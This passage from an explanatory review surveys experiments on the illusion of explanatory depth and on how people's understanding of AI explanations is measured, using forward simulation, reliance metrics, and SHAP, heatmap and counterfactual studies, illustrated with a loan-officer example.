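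| 3 | The other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All items, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

After people explained one thing, their ratings of how well they understood other things fell at least as much as their rating of the thing they had explained. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining something else lowers ratings more, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower.

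The control group's ratings fell too. Beyond that fall, explaining a device lowered its rating by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment and by 0.06 in the third. Ratings of the other items fell by an extra 0.25 and 0.27. Part of the drop reported in earlier studies without a control group may therefore have come from asking people twice. One possible reason is that people assume the researcher repeats a question because their first answer was too high. The remaining differences are also somewhat uncertain, because the explanation groups ended up smaller than the control groups, which suggests that more people gave up when they had to write an explanation.

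The wording of the question does not account for the whole effect. In the second experiment, the instructions for both ratings told participants to consider whether they could explain how each step causes the next. Participants initially rated the six devices 3.47 or 3.56 on average, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment, where the instructions were vaguer. This fits what Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found, though the two experiments had different participants. The ratings still fell after an explanation, and by more than in the control group.

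Meyers and colleagues consider two interpretations. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing at one explanation may make them humbler about the rest. Or there may be no special illusion about explanations, only general overconfidence that any difficult task can reduce. The second interpretation reopens the dispute over whether criticisms of research on general overconfidence, which threaten Trout's argument, also apply to Keil's experiments. Ylikoski argued that they do not, because the experiments show a specific error about explanations. But if explaining a zipper changes what people think they know about snow, the error may be less specific than he supposed.

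An unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson further weakens the usual interpretation. They found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of how well they understood other things by a similar amount. Most adults can explain how to boil an egg, so they presumably did not discover a gap in their knowledge. But the study had no control group that explained nothing, so some of the drop could again have come from rating their understanding a second time.

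The evidence still shows that people's first ratings of how well they understand devices are unstable and usually too high by their own later standards, while their ratings for procedures are not. But the size of the drop in a person's rating is a poor measure of how much that person had overrated their understanding. A loan officer who becomes less confident after explaining a score may have noticed a real gap in their understanding, or may just feel less clever in general. Asking users to explain a decision could still be a useful remedy, but a drop in confidence would not prove that it had worked.

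### Scientists and other people's knowledge

Training may not protect people from the illusion. Ylikoski gives several reasons why scientists might have it too, though he says these hypotheses still need testing. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else. Journals have detailed guidelines for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Scientists at the edge of a field also have no expert explanation to compare with their own, unlike the participants in Keil's experiments.

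Scientists also depend on one another. A researcher judging what her field understands has to include the knowledge of colleagues whose work she is not competent to assess. She cannot judge their understanding from her own sense of understanding, so she has to rely on signs such as reputation. Similarly, the loan officer may feel that "we" understand the model because somebody in the data science department does.

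*The Flatland Fallacy* describes a related bias among psychologists, who may feel that a simple explanation lets them understand something complex. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) also says that scientists' understanding may not differ much from that of laypeople, whose explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. He argues that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what others understand. Relying on other people's knowledge therefore contributes to the illusion, but it is also a reason the illusion often does little harm.

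Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that we should accuse scientists of a general illusion of understanding. Every causal explanation is incomplete, because complete understanding would require knowing every variable and condition. A scientist who treats explanations as provisional and tries to refute them is under no illusion that they are complete. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they see the data, and formal models, which require them to state their assumptions. Both make it harder to mistake hindsight for understanding. An officer could similarly write down what he expects the model to do with the next applicant before he looks at the score.

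### Explanations with little or no content

If the feeling depended on what an explanation tells people, removing the content should remove the feeling. Several experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one just repeated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 people without training in the field rated the bad explanations at −0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16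 with it. Their ratings of the good explanations barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90. The irrelevant neuroscience also swayed students on a neuroscience course, but not experts.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment in several versions with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience again made explanations more appealing, this time good ones as well as bad ones, and it had a larger effect than irrelevant social science or physical science. Adding a picture of a brain scan made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found more broadly that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, even when the reference is irrelevant. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that neuroscience does make explanations more appealing, but only slightly.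 The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave verdicts as mock jurors.

The effect probably has a sensible origin. Brain processes do underlie behaviour, and a reader who knows little neuroscience may reasonably assume that anyone who mentions the frontal lobe has a reason to. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* reports a comparable effect for explanations by purpose. People accept what a feature does as an explanation of why a thing has it, whether a designer or natural selection put it there, and their sense of understanding doesn't vary with the details of the mechanism. "The model checks your credit record to protect the bank from losses" could satisfy an applicant in the same way without telling her how it does so.

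People sometimes feel that they understand something without having received any explanation of it. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) described invented natural phenomena to participants and told them either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not yet understand it. Participants learned nothing about how the phenomenon worked, but they rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood it. The effect disappeared when the scientists' explanation was secret. People apparently counted knowledge as partly their own if they could in principle obtain it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies this idea to search engines and AI, where people may believe that they know what they could easily look up or ask for, and may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

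Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that the mere prospect of an explanation can create the illusion of understanding how an algorithm works. Laws that give people a right to an explanation on request help applicants who use that right, but an applicant who knows she could ask may feel that she already has some grasp of the decision, and so see less need to ask.

An empty explanation can have a similar effect on trust. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues at a photocopier. When somebody asked to jump the queue to copy five pages without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason, 93% agreed, about as many as for the genuine reason of being in a rush (94%). But with twenty pages to copy, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% for the genuine one.

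Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested such placebo explanations with a prototype app that recommended food. Thirty people received either no explanation, one without any real information, or a genuine one. The placebo and the genuine explanation produced similar levels of trust. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two, and it measured trust rather than perceived understanding. It also leaves open whether the placebo would fail when more is at stake, as it did at the photocopier. Someone who accepts "we recommend this meal based on your data" may still object to "we refused your loan based on your data".

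People can also feel that they understand a decision nobody has explained to them, if a human made it. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that human decision-makers are often as much of a black box as algorithms, yet people believe they understand human decisions better. They suggest this is partly because people project how they themselves would decide onto other humans more than onto algorithms. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found the same illusion about doctors in preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. Those who felt they understood human doctors better were more reluctant to use an algorithm, and brief interventions that made the algorithm seem easier to understand reduced this reluctance.

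When people compare an algorithm with a human decision-maker, those who feel they don't understand the algorithm are often right, but they overestimate how well they understand the human. A loan applicant refused by a bank's model may demand an explanation that she would never have demanded from a loan officer, because she thinks she already knows how loan officers decide.

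## How can understanding be tested?

A loan officer who feels that he understands a model's score can check by predicting what the model will do with the next application. Researchers can test explanation methods in a similar way, but they seldom do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. They read the 253 that mentioned anything like a user test in the title or abstract and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tried a method on people.

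The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that describes a user study only in its main text. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. But many of the 128 studies were weak. Some only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) also complain that researchers too rarely test explanations on their intended users.

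### Asking people

The easiest test is a self-rating. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they understood how an AI had made its recommendation. A high rating shows only that people think they understand, and someone who notices what an explanation leaves out may give a low one. In this experiment, people who received no explanation still rated their understanding at 3.67 on average, compared with 3.84 for people who received one.

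In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people who rate an explanation highly are better at predicting the model's output. They used small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. When a participant rated an explanation 5 out of 7 instead of 4, the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. The ratings may therefore be unrelated to people's ability to predict the model's output, although the data don't rule out a modest relationship.

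### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed this as a way to evaluate explanations. Somebody who does it well on new cases has learnt something about how the model behaves. Hase and Bansal ran it in four steps:

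1. Participants study 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back.
3. They study the first 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The improvement from step 2 to step 4, which is meant to measure what the explanations added, might come at least partly from a second look at the same cases. No group in this experiment studied the cases twice without explanations.

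The procedure blocks two ways of passing without understanding. Some explanations reveal the output, as LIME does when it shows a predicted probability, so participants have to predict outputs for cases that come without explanations. People can also pass by giving the correct answer and hoping that the model does too. The review model was right about 81% of the time, so a perfect judge of reviews who knew nothing about the model could predict about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which would reduce that person's score to 50%. Neither precaution would prevent the loan officer who looks up all four scores on a card from passing. People can also understand an explanation and still fail, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learnt when they had to use it.

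Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can work out how changes to an input affect a model's output. In the original proposal, people say what would have to change for the model to give a particular output. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an altered input and asked for the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. This test suits the loan officer because applicants will ask him such questions, and it would expose the mistake of subtracting SHAP values. But he could pass just by reading a counterfactual explanation that mentions the change, so it would be better to ask about a change the explanation doesn't mention.

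Researchers have adapted the test to language models. In the version in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question, first without an explanation and then with one. However, people draw different conclusions from the same explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that says a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live for about 80 years on average. Only some readers would feel able to predict what the model would say about a parrot. In that study, people therefore make a prediction only where the explanation implies an answer, and set the other cases aside. This makes the scores more consistent, but it excludes cases where ordinary readers would guess and might guess wrong. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for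 every case so that explanations that apply to very few cases would have no advantage.

According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), both kinds of simulation provide evidence about an explanation's faithfulness as well as its intelligibility. Someone who perfectly understands an unfaithful explanation will make wrong predictions, so researchers can't attribute a low score to the reader's misunderstanding unless they have checked faithfulness separately.

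### Stating the rule and spotting errors

Researchers can also ask people to write down how the model decides, then compare their answers with the model. For the loan model, a good answer would be that the bank refuses only self-employed applicants with a bad item. The officer with the card might never have noticed this. But an officer could repeat a sentence he has read without understanding it, as the physics novice did with the law of refraction. Another might apply the rule correctly but be unable to put it into words.

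To test whether people can detect errors, researchers include some wrong outputs and see who objects. Someone who objects to everything will catch every error, so researchers also have to count objections to correct outputs. Passing shows that a person can tell when an output is wrong, which is what the bank wants from its officers. But someone who already knows the right answer can pass without understanding the model. An officer who does understand it can also miss an error if he doesn't know how often such borrowers repay.

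### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results on an artificial task, which they call a proxy task, carry over to real decisions. People saw 24 photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for six of them. It explained its answers either with four photos of similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and every participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

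In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers and explanations to help.

| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predict the AI | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
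| Predict the AI | Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Judge the meal | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judge the meal | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judge the meal | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judge the meal | Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People did equally well on the prediction task with either format, so the task would not have shown a designer that people recovered from the AI's errors much more often when they saw similar meals. People who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredients and trusted them more, although they did worse with that format when the AI was wrong. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the two formats. People who only predicted the AI's decisions preferred similar meals.

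Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. They suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them and accept the AI's answer. If so, a prediction task can be a reasonable test of what people are able to learn from an explanation but a poor guide to what they will learn from it at work. In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so asking people to describe their reasoning may change it.

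### Decisions made with the AI's advice

The accuracy of people's final decisions matters most in practice, but it is hard to interpret. It depends on how often the AI is right, which we can call *a*, and on two things about the person. The agreement rate is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person gives the AI's answer, and the recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person gives the right answer. Then

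accuracy = *a* × agreement rate + (1 − *a*) × recovery rate

Suppose an explanation makes people follow the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong:

| | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| With an explanation | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

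With the better AI, accuracy rises from (0.7 × 0.80) + (0.3 × 0.40) = 0.68 to (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.15) = 0.71. A researcher using this AI would report that the explanation improved decisions, and one using the worse AI would report that it harmed them, although people deferred to the AI to the same extent in both studies. With these rates, the explanation raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 62.5% of the time.

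Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against reporting only accuracy and show that reporting only how often people follow the AI's advice isn't enough either. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the person may get 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the decisions right, depending on which seven they follow.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The other also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details, each with a written explanation. The agreement rate, for accepting correct advice, was 67.8% in the first group and 77.4% in the second.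 The recovery rate, for rejecting wrong advice, was 43.8% in the first and 35.4% in the second. Overall accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 55.8% and 56.4%, and almost all of the second group's advantage would have disappeared. Both groups would also have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time, which requires no understanding.

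### What to compare the results with

To find out what an explanation adds, a study needs a group that sees the AI's answers without explanations. Otherwise, readers could credit the explanations with gains that came from the answers. In the experiment with meals, people got 46% right on their own, 68% with only the AI's answers, and 74% with both answers and explanations. The answers alone therefore account for 22 of the 28 percentage points gained. The remaining six are rather uncertain because the group that saw only answers had just 19 people.

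Another problem arises when people can solve the task unaided. Suppose an officer ignores the model and judges 80% of applicants correctly on his own. If his mistakes are independent of the model's, his agreement rate and recovery rate will both be 0.80. He will seem good at catching the model's errors even if he has read none of the explanations. Such a task also leaves little room for explanations to help, and the results may not apply to decisions for which people need the AI.

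Researchers can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if this first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, so only disagreements are informative. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may cling to their first answer. Choosing a task that people know nothing about doesn't help, because they may not recognise a wrong answer even if they understand how the model reached it.

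### How much should people rely on the AI?

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly bases its definition on the ability to tell the two apart and act accordingly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such definitions confuse how much people rely on the AI with how well they choose when to rely on it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. In their framework, the appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

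Suppose an officer and the loan model disagree about 100 applicants, and in each case one of them is right. Fifty of the applications are ordinary, and the model is right about 45 of those. The other 50 include documents that the model can't read, and it is right about only 15. If the officer always followed the model, he would get 60 right, and if he never did, he would get 40. The better of these, 60, is the baseline. The best he can do is follow the model on ordinary applications and his own judgement on the others, which would get 45 + 35 = 80 right. He would then be following the model in 50% of the cases, which is the appropriate reliance level.

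Even then, he follows wrong advice on five ordinary applications. These count as overreliance under the usual definition, though he had no way to tell that the advice was wrong and was right to follow the model.

Now suppose he follows the model on 40 ordinary applications and 30 with documents, chosen at random within each group. On average, he gets 60 right, no more than if he had always followed it. He follows the model too often, 70% of the time, but that explains only part of his shortfall from the best possible result of 80. If he still followed it 70 times but chose the best cases, he would get 72 right. Guo and colleagues call the drop from 80 to 72 reliance loss and the drop from 72 to 60 discrimination loss. They divide each by 20, the difference between the best possible result and the baseline, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.

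The two losses call for different remedies. An officer who relies on the model too much may only need to know how often it is right. One who follows it on the wrong applications needs help telling which ones it gets right. This second problem, discrimination loss, was by far the larger one when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test.

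## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An officer who follows the loan model on the wrong applications needs to know how it treats different kinds of applicant, which explanations are supposed to show him. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran a forward simulation test with SHAP explanations of loan predictions and asked people at each stage how well they thought they understood the model.

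### Sixteen loan requests

The participants played private lenders on a website where people ask strangers for loans. A random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. It used seven features, including credit record, self-employment, gender and number of dependents. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time. Features that raised a borrower's predicted risk had a red background and those that lowered it had a blue one, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. Participants could also load other requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model predicted.

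Forty people from a university mailing list did this on a video call with a moderator. Another 107, all crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, did it alone. The crowd workers first spent about five minutes looking at predictions without SHAP values. Then everyone went through the same four steps:

1. They explored the explanations for up to ten minutes.
2. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
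3. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
4. They saw how many they had got right, along with the model's predictions and the SHAP values.

After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's features, a 4 meant they understood which features mattered more, and a 7 meant they understood the effect of each value and how the features interact.

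| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, people chose one of five ranges for a borrower's risk, such as 0 to 20%. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or the safest of three borrowers. Guessing every time would give about 1.9 correct answers out of eight. The people with a moderator got 2.85 right on average, and the crowd workers got 2.66, so both groups beat chance by only about one question. By the end, the crowd workers also rated their own understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

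Six of the people on video calls thought aloud, and their comments suggest what went wrong. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which made no sense to him. He had missed that another feature also contributed. Some expected risk to rise or fall steadily with a feature such as the number of dependents, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. The case of the self-employed man with the clean record involved a similar mistake with only two features.

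### An illusion or a hard test?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that their participants fell for the illusion of explanatory depth. The participants' ratings did fall, but without a control group we can't tell whether this reflects an illusion or ordinary modesty after a hard test. In experiments by Meyers and colleagues, ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points even among people who had only copied out a text. The ratings of Chromik and colleagues' crowd workers fell by slightly less, 0.14, after they wrote an explanation. The ratings of participants with a moderator fell by 0.65, but having a researcher on the call may also have made them more modest.

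The crowd workers' ratings fell sharply, by 0.99, only when they saw their results. Someone who learns that she got three out of eight right has good reason to lower her rating, even if it was sensible when she gave it. The test was also harder than the middle of the rating scale implied. A person who rates herself a 4 claims to know which features matter more, and she may be right about that but still unable to place a stranger's risk within the correct 20-point range.

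People's reactions to their scores are better evidence of overconfidence. On average, crowd workers lowered their ratings even when they had got five of the eight questions right, so they had apparently expected a higher score. People with a moderator, who had spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, kept their ratings roughly steady when they had got four right.

Nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether the SHAP values improved anyone's score. The crowd workers' ratings rose by 0.42 when they received the explanations, but the study has no matching figure for the change in their test scores. A better design would also give the test to a group without explanations and ask everyone to estimate their score before seeing it. The difference between the estimated and actual scores would measure overconfidence, so researchers wouldn't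 have to infer it from a fall in ratings.

### Earlier experiments

In a 2020 experiment with small neural networks, Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing explanations. They tested five explanation methods and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two combinations of method and task. LIME helped people predict the outputs of a model that classified incomes, and a method that compares each case with typical examples helped them predict how an output would change if the input changed.

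*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested models that people can read directly, in several experiments with 3,800 participants. The models were linear and predicted apartment prices by adding up weighted features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either a few features or many. People who saw a formula with few features were best at predicting its output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the details overloaded them.

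In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), participants studied saliency maps alongside the outputs of a neural network that classifies images, then predicted its output for new images. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study found no clear link between how faithful the maps were and how well people predicted. With some sets of images, people did worse with more faithful maps. But the maps came from different methods and differed in appearance and complexity, so it is hard to tell which difference affected people's predictions.

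### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues varied only faithfulness. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them wavy lines, each made of 200 points. Participants predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B.

The researchers made each line out of random movements and added a bump 30 points long at a random place. The line belonged to Class A if the bump was a peak and to Class B if it was a valley. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, which made the bump hard to identify. The AI was simulated and always classified the line by its bump. A heatmap, like those from feature attribution methods, highlighted part of the line. In one group, the highlighted part matched the bump. In the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump.

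Even a perfect heatmap only showed people where to look, so they still had to work out that the AI was distinguishing peaks from valleys. They predicted the AI's answer in 20 training trials, seeing its actual answer after each prediction, and then in 20 test trials without feedback. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the bump | People | Correct predictions in the test | People who described the right pattern |
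|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with 70% or 55% overlap did clearly worse than people with perfect heatmaps. The comparison between people with 85% overlap and those with perfect heatmaps was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points at 85% to a gain of two. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out an extra loss of ten points or more. There may therefore be a threshold above 70% overlap, below which this kind of explanation is almost useless.

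This is surprising, because at 70% the highlighted part still covered about 21 of the bump's 30 points. People may no longer have been able to get anything useful from the heatmap, or it may have drawn their attention to the wrong part of the line. A group without heatmaps would have helped to settle this. It would also have shown directly how much the perfect heatmaps improved people's predictions, though few people could probably have found the bump without them.

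Participants varied widely in how well they predicted the AI, which the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, and many of the others did little better than guessing. An average of 69% is what you would get if 23 people were right 92% of the time and the other 28 guessed. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations reduced the number of people who could predict the AI at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

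Baer and colleagues don't know why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some may not have understood what a heatmap is for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighting, for instance by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, and not the shape of the line. The six of them who had perfect heatmaps knew which part of the line the AI relied on but not which shape mattered there, much like someone who sees a saliency map highlight a person's teeth.

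### Good predictions and wrong reasons

Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Of the 14 people who described the right pattern, 12 predicted well. The link between describing the pattern and predicting well was weaker with 85% overlap, where only eight of the 17 people who described the right pattern got at least 16 trials right.

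Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. An abstract pattern is hard to describe in a few words, and the answers are hard to mark. The two markers initially disagreed about 27 of the 200 answers, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. But some participants may have learned which highlighted shapes went with which class without forming a correct idea of the rule. Like the loan officer with the card, they would pass a forward simulation test but give a false reason if they had to explain the AI's decision to someone else.

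People's ratings of their own understanding were even less reliable. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did. Yet these last two groups predicted little better than chance, and only six of their 98 members described the right pattern.

Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and prediction accuracy rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. With perfect heatmaps, the correlations for five ratings, of qualities such as understanding and completeness, were between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. Even with perfect heatmaps, the ratings distinguished better from worse predictors mainly among people who were doing well, and were almost uninformative among the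 rest.

With only about 50 people in each group, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated. If it is, ratings are useful only when the explanation is known to be faithful. The researchers in this experiment knew whether the explanations were faithful because they had built the AI's rule themselves. Developers of real models can only estimate faithfulness, and different methods can give different results.

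### Counterfactuals with a range

An ordinary counterfactual explanation describes a single altered case, such as that a model would have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 100 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 95 to 105 square metres, which might give people a better idea of how the model behaves. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds with 236 people, using a random forest that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. Other participants received SHAP values or no explanation.

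In the first part, people saw a house, the AI's prediction and any explanation their group received, and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals were more accurate than those without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The other two kinds of explanation did not significantly improve accuracy. In the second part, people saw only the house and estimated both its true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.

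Röber and colleagues describe the first part's result as a gain in model understanding, but people could do well in that part by staying close to the AI's prediction, which was on the screen. In a third part, participants could let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves, and those with interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those without explanations. This group may have been more accurate in the first part because they deferred to the AI more. The second part is a better test of whether people had learned how the model behaves, and Röber and colleagues accept that little understanding carried over to it.

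The study also doesn't establish that intervals are better than single counterfactuals. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. With about 59 people per group, and ten features for each person to keep track of, the study could also have missed a small improvement in how well people predicted the AI.

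### Rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that the form of an explanation affected people's predictions. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, using six attributes of each. Participants saw simplified stand-ins for the network. One group saw a list of weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, another saw a decision tree to follow question by question, and a third saw both, one at a time. The stand-ins agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the experiment.

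The 340 participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others. People with the decision tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs correctly when they could see it and 63.9% from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Seeing the explanation made no significant difference for people with weights. They seem to have remembered the gist, such as which attributes count strongly for or against a class, while the exact questions and thresholds in a tree are easier to read than to remember.

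A loan officer who always has the decision tree in front of him doesn't need to remember it. But if he rates his understanding while looking at the tree, the rating won't show how well he would answer an applicant's question over the phone without it.

Neither format was better for both kinds of data. For mushrooms, people who could see their explanation scored 78.7% with the tree and 65.6% with weights. For wine, people working from memory scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the mushroom data contained more relationships that weights capture badly, although the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The loan model has such a relationship too, between the bad item and self-employment, and a tree that tests one and then the other reproduces it exactly.

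People then tried to change one attribute of each case so that the network would give the opposite output, which they found harder. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly. In an earlier study with 24 students, the researchers had noticed that some people repeated a change they had made before, as an officer would if he told every refused applicant to find a salaried job. The researchers later built a computer model of how people reason with these explanations and used it to estimate that people with the tree did this in about 43% of trials.

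Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation, so the results show which format works better but not how much either helps compared with seeing the network's outputs alone. Participants also saw the network's answer after each of their first 40 predictions, and may have learned part of its behaviour from those answers. Another 300 people, almost half of those who tried to take part, were excluded because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the task and the explanations. The results therefore come from people who could already read the explanations, and would probably be worse for a general audience.

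### What readers add to an explanation

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that don't follow from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK and two simple models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. One was a decision tree and the other was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Both models are easy to inspect, so the researchers could make sure every explanation was faithful.

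Each participant saw four explanations: the model itself, a chart of each feature's overall importance, a picture of how the prediction changed as two features varied, and a counterfactual explanation. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the two statements. For example, one statement about the chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer because the chart showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

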